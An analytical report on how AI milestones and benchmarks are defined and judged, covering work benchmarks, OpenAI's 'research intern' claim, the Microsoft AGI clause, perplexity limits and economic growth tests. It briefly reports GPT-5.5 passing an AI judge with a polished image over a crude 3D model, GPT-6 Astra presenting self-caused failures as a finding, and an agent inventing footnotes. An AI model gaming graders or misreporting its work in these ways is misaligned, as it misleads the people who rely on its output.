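Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a more precise criticism. A GDPval task comes with only the information it needs, and the AI gets one written brief and submits one result. An office worker has to find the right file among hundreds, ask what the boss wants, and remember what the company decided last month. Some work also produces no document. On Justified Posteriors, a podcast about the economics of AI, one speaker argued that much of knowledge work is coordination between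 people, which a test of finished documents leaves out. GDPval's human judges also agreed only 70% of the time, so many of the wins and losses may have depended on the judges' taste.

Two other benchmarks of paid work gave very different results that month:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly design and multimedia |
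| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them | Clients had paid for them |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Materials | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant files | Only what is needed |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. If a forecaster had named "AI matches professionals at paid computer work" as a milestone without specifying a test, they could have used the first score to claim it had been reached or the second to claim it was still far off.

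### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

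When the index came out, the best rate was 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of this rise came from a better set-up. The newer models had up to a day per project instead of an hour, and a second AI agent criticised their drafts until it approved them. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same set-up, apart from a bigger budget to cover its higher price.

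Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to pass roughly 3% of the earlier models' projects, about the same share as human evaluators had passed. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. For one of these projects, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, which AI agents do badly. The judge did rank the models correctly, so it may be good enough for following a trend, but it is far too inaccurate for deciding whether a model has reached a fixed level. GPT-5.5 would have reached a 15% milestone according to the AI judge, but only Fable 5 would have reached it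 according to the human evaluators.

On METR's software tasks, AI fails more often as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index projects its success rate stays flat or even rises slightly with the time a person needs. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it can't transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly. These results also undermine the common practice of extending METR's time horizon to other kinds of work, such as expecting AI to do any month-long job once its software time horizon reaches a month.

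### Nearly finished work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho also tested AI on three tasks from the staff's own work. An AI-built copy of an interactive economic model looked good but gave wrong predictions. An AI-written article had so many small errors that, even after giving about forty comments, Ho preferred to start again. When asked to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, one agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Ho found the copying tedious rather than hard. But METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, so a five-hour horizon on software tasks corresponds to three to eight minutes on these.

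In a larger test in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without help. Epoch AI's staff graded the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding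 about the models it was testing.

By November there were newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a milestone set on that index would miss this difference. The 17-point gap is large, but uncertain because there were so few tasks.

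Simple arithmetic can produce a result close to an average of 82% with no finished tasks. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 20 criteria. If AI has an independent 85% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 4% of the time. If the chance for each rises to 97%, it will meet all 20 about 54% of the time. Mistakes tend to come in clusters, so the jump would be less sharp in practice. Still, the share of work that needs no fixing can stay near zero for years and then climb quickly. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would take people weeks, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

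Both kinds of score are therefore awkward milestones, because an average can be high long before anyone can hand over the work, while the share of finished tasks gives hardly any warning. It is better to track both, and to treat a high average with few finished tasks as a sign that large changes might be close.

### Which scores travel badly

Scores carry over least when the test has features that the real work lacks. The most important of these is probably that the AI can easily check its own answers. According to Redwood Research, this helps in two ways. During training, a company can automatically reward the model for right answers. When the model is later put to work, it can write its own tests and try again when they fail, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. On a task that is hard to check, the model may never detect its mistakes. Redwood Research thinks the biggest drop in ability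 comes as soon as the AI can't easily check its own work, even if its developer still can.

Clear instructions also help AI on tests, because someone has already decided what a good result would be. Redwood Research finds that AI judges this rather poorly in many fields, and that its judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. A test with little background to learn also removes the advantage of people who know a project well, as the developers in METR's trial did after five years.

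A score on checkable tasks is still good evidence about other work that is just as easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics. But most AI research needs expensive experiments or considerable judgement, so such scores are much weaker evidence that AI will soon automate it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human technique and could spend thousands of dollars on computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of its improvement. The test covered only one technique, so the figure could be very different for another.

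A better milestone would use a random sample of work that several organisations need, and have the people who asked for the work judge the results. For example, it might require them to accept half of the AI's first submissions without changes. Cotra suggests a similar measure inside AI companies, the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This is more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because a company that stops checking the code is trusting AI's judgement with its own product. But a company in a hurry could also raise this share by lowering its standards.

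### How quickly the results go out of date

METR's first trial ended in June 2025. If time horizons have doubled every four months since then, they are now nearly twenty times as long. A slowdown among developers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore not evidence about Claude Fable 5.2. Becker and colleagues said at the time that later models might well speed up the same developers. Recruiting for, running and analysing a careful trial takes months, so its results will nearly always describe tools that many people have stopped using.

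Even an up-to-date trial would measure only how fast individuals finish tasks. It couldn't show how people would reorganise their work after a few years with AI, or whether their company gets more done, since faster coding may just lengthen the queue for review.

Repeating a test on each new generation of models is more useful than running it once, because a trend goes out of date more slowly than a single score. But the test has to stay the same. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Dropping the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do. However, if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, new models could go on failing every remaining task while AI takes over most of the office's work.

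## How disputed milestones were defined and ruled on

Even when a test stays the same for years, someone has to decide what counts as passing it. Forecasters usually write the rules long before any machine is close to passing, when they can only guess how one might do it. The people who later apply the rules may have money or a reputation at stake.

### A bet and a forecasting question

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $10,000 each, for charity, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil said it would. Turing had left many details open, so the two men published their own rules:

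- Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece.
- Each judge decides which of the four are human and ranks them from least to most human.
- The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank has to match or beat those of at least two of the three people.
- Nobody has to tell the truth, so the computer can invent a childhood.

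They defined a human as a biological person, as that term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced. Without that definition, a contestant in 2029 could consult a chatbot during the test. Each man, or someone he nominates, also sits on the three-member committee that runs the test, so neither can rule on it alone.

The bet runs to the end of 2029, and apparently nobody has held the full test yet. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations doesn't settle it, because the rules require two-hour interviews. That length was in the rules from the start, so Kapor can't be accused of raising the standard later. The bet's weakness is that someone has to make the effort to enter a system that pretends to be a person, which isn't what AI companies mostly sell, so Kapor could win because nobody enters one.

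In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
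- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to do things like explain its answers or describe its progress in the game, a requirement meant to rule out a bundle of narrow programs.

Chatbots now easily meet the intent of the question, but it is hard to check whether they meet its criteria. GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics in 2023, above the required level of about 600. But language models learn from a large part of the web, and outsiders can't count the SAT papers in their training data. The limit on those papers made sense for the systems of 2020, whose builders often chose the training data for one task. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so a judge would have to decide what would have won. *Montezuma's Revenge* was a famous challenge for the AI methods of the 2010s, but few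 companies now have a reason to spend 100 hours on it, so a forecast on this question is partly a forecast of whether anyone will try.

Kurzweil and Kapor can stage their test themselves whenever they find a contestant. The Metaculus question depends on a contest, a company's records and other people's interest in a game, none of which its writers controlled.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI promised what Altman called an "intern-level AI research assistant" by a set date, but gave hardly any criteria for it. Interns' abilities vary, so people could interpret the term very differently. OpenAI published its definition in September 2026, in the same post that announced success.

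That definition covers well-defined tasks of up to a few days, done under human direction. It sets no minimum success rate, so a system that failed nine such tasks in ten could arguably meet it. It also sets no limit on how much help a person may give.

OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 *agent-workdays* for every workday of human labour, the figure that drew most attention. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the time its AI agents spent running and dividing by eight hours. A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours each reaches 3.1 in a day, whether or not the agents produce anything useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every human day, which is a much stronger claim.

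Other figures also measured activity. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that they also had far more computing power.

The most relevant evidence was how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict it. But the definition mentions a few working days, and eight hours is only one. An AI classifier judged whether the tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome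 was uncertain. In research, those may well be the harder tasks, so the true success rate could be lower.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI controlled every step, from choosing and defining the goal to measuring the results and declaring success. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate, and OpenAI did publish several unflattering ones. But the definition was so loose that OpenAI could have made the same announcement about a considerably weaker system. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence of how good the system is, and the figures on success and intervention are more useful than OpenAI's claim to have met the goal.

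The next goal has not been defined in advance either. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, plan to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" then.

### AGI in a contract

OpenAI's definitions had more serious consequences in its dealings with Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019. For years their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the test for AGI changed.

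OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Informed people disagree about how to apply this definition. The writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra replied on Planned Obsolescence that it didn't, since it still couldn't do useful things like managing a profitable vending machine. A paraphrase can also change the threshold. Fortune (2025) described the definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. That version leaves out physical work and the need for autonomy, and it requires only matching humans, not outperforming them.

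Fortune reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The two companies had apparently agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. According to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

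Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but this test still needed judgement, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the money. Profit was also a poor measure of how much an AI could do, since a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs, while competition could hold down the profits of a company whose AI could do almost any job.

That October, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. This dealt with the worst conflict of interest, but the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would use. The agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, with or without AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's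 confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with no fixed end date.

In a joint statement published by Microsoft in February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel.

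Willison and The Verge both concluded from this wording that the clause no longer applies. They must be right about the payments, but part of the clause may still apply, because the announcement also doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which a ruling by the panel could have ended early.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried using a charter, a profit figure and a panel to determine when AGI had been reached, then mostly settled for fixed dates. They had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. But if two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake couldn't make AGI work as a contractual term, forecasters who use it without a definition are unlikely to do better.

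### What if the people left?

Cotra avoids the term AGI and asks instead what would happen to a sector's output if nobody could work in it any more. Planned Obsolescence gives three milestones:

- *Adequacy*: the machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
- *Parity*: taking away the AI would slow the sector down more than taking away the people.
- *Supremacy*: taking away the people would increase output. Chess is already like this, because a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

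Cotra argues that no major sector has ever reached adequacy. Without machines, farm output would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people it would fall by 100%, because combine harvesters need drivers. The two losses can total more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

Here is how the milestones might look for AI research, with invented numbers. They include Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation", which requires that progress at the leading AI company slow by less than 25% if the company fired all its technical staff.

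| Output without people | Output without AI | Latest milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | None |
| 2% | 40% | Adequacy |
| 45% | 30% | Parity |
| 80% | 20% | Full automation |
| 105% | 15% | Supremacy |

Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time. She guesses that AI will reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. If asked when AI will be able to do AI research, she could therefore answer "two years" or "five years", depending on which milestone is meant.

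Parity is ambiguous because a sector can reach it either when its machines become self-reliant or when its people can no longer do much without them. If farming without machines would produce only 3% of today's output, then machines that could produce 4% without people would have reached parity. The Automated Coder milestone has the same ambiguity, since it also compares losing the people with losing the AI.

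AI may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would test for it by handing over its research to AI that could barely cope. Cotra thinks that if AI agents had to take over all AI research today, they would probably get stuck within weeks. But she wouldn't be totally shocked if tens of thousands of them, writing piles of terrible code, could eventually make some progress. A company could run a smaller test by giving agents one project and a computing budget and forbidding staff to work on the project for two months. Success would be good evidence, though a short project wouldn't test whether agents could deal with everything that breaks over several years.

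*Self-sufficient AI* goes further, requiring AI systems that, together with the robots, power plants and chip factories they depend on, could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Companies would have to build these systems and facilities, so the milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. Cotra sees that as an advantage because she expects AI companies to automate their supply chain as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts they will has a real disagreement with her about the future.

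Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* records their disagreement over when AI will meet this definition. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. Lee doubts that robots will soon have hands as good as ours or work for years without expensive repairs. He also points out that much of what chip-factory workers know isn't written down, so if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

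Nobody can run this test either, and Cotra expects a period when robots and AI do most of the work but it isn't clear how replaceable the last few people are. One of her weaker versions looks more practical. It measures how many people an AI population would still need if the AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests the number might eventually be thousands, while Lee thinks it would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions. Researchers could follow that number as it falls, without waiting for it to reach zero, for instance by tracking how many workers a chip factory needs for a given output.

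### A limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a milestone at which AI companies should stop. The paper argues for comparing companies' models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the uncertainty at each token is, on average, about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

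Pachocki would measure this after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies would agree not to go beyond a certain level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

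The proposal uses an exact scale but doesn't specify which capabilities it expects. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. The milestone for lifting a limit is even vaguer. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

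Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons why it would make a poor limit. The main one is that it misses *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the scores that Kaplan used, which come from Anthropic's own combined measure of capability:

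| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone tracking only this measure would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

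Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among downloadable reasoning models, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best of them did overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly once companies had no other way to improve their models.

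Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to make the loss look worse.

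The third objection is that a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it measures average surprise per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 91. If one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's splits it into 182, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second model appears to be far ahead. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing total surprise by the number of characters instead would remove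 this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve, provided a reasonable third party does the judging. Pachocki doesn't name one. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the transition could arrive while every company is still within the limit.

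Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Perplexity would be a useful addition because a sharp fall is worth knowing about. Companies have little reason to distort it as long as it has no consequences for them, but it becomes much less trustworthy once it can force them to stop work.

### Rules for writing a milestone

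These cases suggest five rules.

1. *Choose an event that someone could observe.* Adequacy has a clear definition, but it could happen without anybody knowing. Where the real question is hypothetical, like what would happen without people, pick a smaller test that somebody could actually run. Include a success rate and say how much help is allowed.
2. *Give one date for the event and another for the verdict.* Publish the criteria when you announce the date. OpenAI's promise had a clear deadline, but its definition came out with the result.
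3. *Name the judge.* Ideally this is someone who gains nothing from either answer. Failing that, opponents can share the job, as Kurzweil and Kapor do. The judge should be able to start without waiting for an interested party to make a declaration.
4. *Say what happens if a source disappears.* Contests close, companies stop publishing figures and tests go out of fashion. Add a sentence about what the milestone is meant to show, and say whether the judge should follow the intent or the letter if the two come apart.
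5. *Predict an effect, and give it its own deadline.* Otherwise people can agree that the milestone has been reached and go on arguing about whether it mattered. Pachocki's window for perplexity needs at least one named capability that should appear inside it.

Following all five makes a milestone longer and duller, and won't prevent every dispute. Being easy to check is also not enough reason to choose an event. Microsoft and OpenAI's profit test, for example, was fairly easy to check but had almost nothing to do with general intelligence.

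### The research intern, rewritten

Here is a version of the research intern milestone that OpenAI could have published in October 2025. The numbers are only suggestions.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show whether AI can do the work of a junior researcher who gets clear instructions. If the rules don't cover a case, the judge follows this purpose. |
| Event | An OpenAI system completes at least 20 of 40 research tasks. |
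| Tasks | The judge draws them at random from work that OpenAI's researchers have planned for summer 2026. Each must have a clear end point, and a skilled researcher must expect it to take two to five days. |
| Help allowed | One written brief, and up to 30 minutes of a person's time per task. |
| Standard | Two outside researchers would accept the result from a human intern without redoing any of it. A third settles disagreements. |
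| Dates | The system finishes by 30 September 2026, and the judge publishes a verdict by 31 December 2026. |
| Judge | METR, without payment from OpenAI. |
| Fallbacks | If METR can't do it, the British government's AI Security Institute takes over. If OpenAI can't share its tasks, the judge uses 40 that it wrote and sealed in advance. If no outside judge gets access, the milestone counts as missed. |
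| Predicted effect | OpenAI's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises at least 1.5 times as much in the year to 30 September 2027 as in the year to 30 September 2025. If the index closes, METR picks a replacement by 31 March 2027. |

The judge draws the tasks because researchers might otherwise submit tasks that suit AI, or withhold them, as developers did in METR's follow-up trial. The 30-minute limit lets researchers give some direction, which any intern needs, but prevents them from quietly doing the hard part.

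Forty tasks can't measure ability very precisely. A system that could do 40% of such tasks would pass about 13% of the time, and one that could do 60% would fail about 7% of the time. More tasks would reduce these errors but take longer to judge. If two judges each spend two hours on every result, forty tasks take 160 hours, or four weeks of one person's time.

When a company makes the promise, it is fair to count a lack of access as a miss, because the company can grant access. An outside forecaster should record "unknown" instead, since a company may refuse access for reasons unrelated to how good its AI is.

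The comparison year ends in September 2025 because a later year would already include some of the predicted effect. OpenAI's median researcher still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Scores could still rise faster for another reason, such as a new training method, so a faster rise wouldn't prove that the AI intern caused it. It would be more informative if scores didn't rise faster, because that would count against the idea that an AI intern soon makes AI research much faster.

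OpenAI's published figures aren't enough to determine whether its system would have passed. They don't show how long the human interventions took, or how often agents finished a multi-day task to a standard an outsider would accept.

Most of this wording could stay for the automated researcher due in March 2028, but the task would have to change. The system would get a broad research area and a computing budget and choose its own questions. The judges would compare its results with those of human teams given the same area and budget. OpenAI still has fifteen months to publish a test like this before it has a result to defend.

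## Economic statistics: looking for the effect itself

Forecasters could avoid many arguments about what a machine can do by watching the economy instead. If AI is going to multiply economic growth, the increase should eventually appear in official figures, which AI companies don't produce. Some researchers think milestones should be defined by such effects rather than by any level of AI ability.

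### The case against capability milestones

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that AI's effects on the world do not suddenly change at any threshold of capability, and that businesses and governments have no reason to do anything differently if a company announces that it has built AGI.

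Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life, as distinct from its invention. A better model changes the economy only after people have built useful products with it, trained staff, reorganised their work and rewritten some laws. Those changes happen only as fast as people can make them, and they took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted. Workers also move to tasks that AI can't yet do as it makes other tasks cheap. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity as a "normal" technology, so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant.

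"AGI is not a milestone" contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked and affected the war almost at once. The essay expects that AGI's arrival won't be obvious and its effects won't be immediate. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. AI can't outperform a medical researcher unless society lets it run experiments on patients, so the definition describes the state of the world as much as the machine. It can be applied only after the change it was supposed to signal has happened.

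This is a good argument against using AGI as a milestone, but it is weaker against narrower milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception in the essay for AI speeding up its own development without limit. They doubt this will happen, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it.

The exception has since become more prominent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation whose first agenda item is how to measure progress towards self-improving AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of change. For instance, AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a better way to run them. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI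 agents.

They expect fast progress in AI, so new benchmark records and famous proofs hardly count against their view. Testing that view requires evidence about the economy or about AI research itself.

### How long electric motors took

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of slow diffusion in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then rose quickly.

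In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put everything on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money. David found that the spread of individual motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

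In 1900, electricity had almost no visible effect on productivity figures. Some economists think AI is at the same stage. Fortune (2026) describes their idea of a J-curve, in which companies invest heavily in a technology before it brings returns, so productivity dips before it climbs. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is less sure, saying that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Both views fit the data so far, because the figures during the dip look much the same whether or not the technology will eventually raise productivity.

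### Six tests for runaway growth

The economist William Nordhaus chose a set of economic milestones well before the current AI boom. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he asked whether computing might make growth accelerate without limit. He explained his tests for this more fully in a 2017 revision and published the final version in 2021. The 2017 revision defines the singularity, for practical purposes, as growth of more than 20% a year.

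In Nordhaus's model, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs to production. If businesses still need human labour, it takes up a growing share of their costs and better computers eventually stop mattering, much as in Amdahl's law. If businesses can replace labour, computers and software take over production, and growth keeps accelerating because they can also produce more computers and software.

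There are six tests:

1. *Substitution*: when capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, businesses should increase their use of it, relative to labour, by more than 10%.
2. *Productivity growth*: this should speed up, because that is what a singularity consists of.
3. *Capital's share of income*: this should rise towards 100% as machines do more of the work.
4. *Capital relative to output*: the stock of capital, adjusted for quality, should grow faster and faster compared with output.
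5. *Information capital*: computers, software and similar assets should become a growing share of all capital.
6. *Hidden gains*: if official figures miss improvements in information technology, productivity should speed up in the other industries that use it.

In 2017 the economy weakly passed two tests and failed three, and the result on substitution was unclear. Nordhaus then extended the trends in the two it passed. Capital's share of income was around 40% and rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. In the model, growth passes 20% a year once that share exceeds 80%. On this trend, the share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and that it would "flash warning signals" early enough for people to prepare.

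### The tests repeated in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) repeats three of the tests every month and adds other indicators. It explains why it dropped the remaining three:

| Test | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Unclear | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth | Failed | No evidence |
| Capital's share of income | Weak pass | Strong evidence |
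| Capital relative to output | Failed | Dropped: could move either way |
| Information capital | Weak pass | Strong for software and R&D, mild for computing equipment |
| Hidden gains | Failed | Dropped: no regular data |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve indicators for evidence of a transformation. Six showed no evidence, down from seven in May, four showed mild evidence, up from three, and two showed strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall.

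The researchers compare each indicator with the range they would expect if it had stayed near its 2010 level, so an indicator that has kept rising since then can score as "strong" without any recent change. Both of the strong indicators are continuing trends that began before chatbots existed, which makes them poor evidence that AI is now transforming the economy. Even if nothing were happening, each indicator would have a one-in-five chance of scoring at least "mild" by luck, so two or three of the twelve might do so.

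The ratio of capital to output can fail as a milestone because forecasters disagree about which way it would move. Nordhaus expected it to rise. The Stanford researchers think it would eventually fall, because each machine would produce more as technology improved. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) similarly expects any real break to appear as more output per dollar of capital, which it says no earlier wave of technology, including electrification and computers, achieved. But that sign could take about thirteen years of large-scale use to appear in American national accounts.

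Substitution may not be essential either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which labour and capital start out as complements, and runaway growth still occurs. AI systems gather data from their work and improve at individual tasks until they can replace people at them. In such an economy, the substitution test could fail for years before the singularity.

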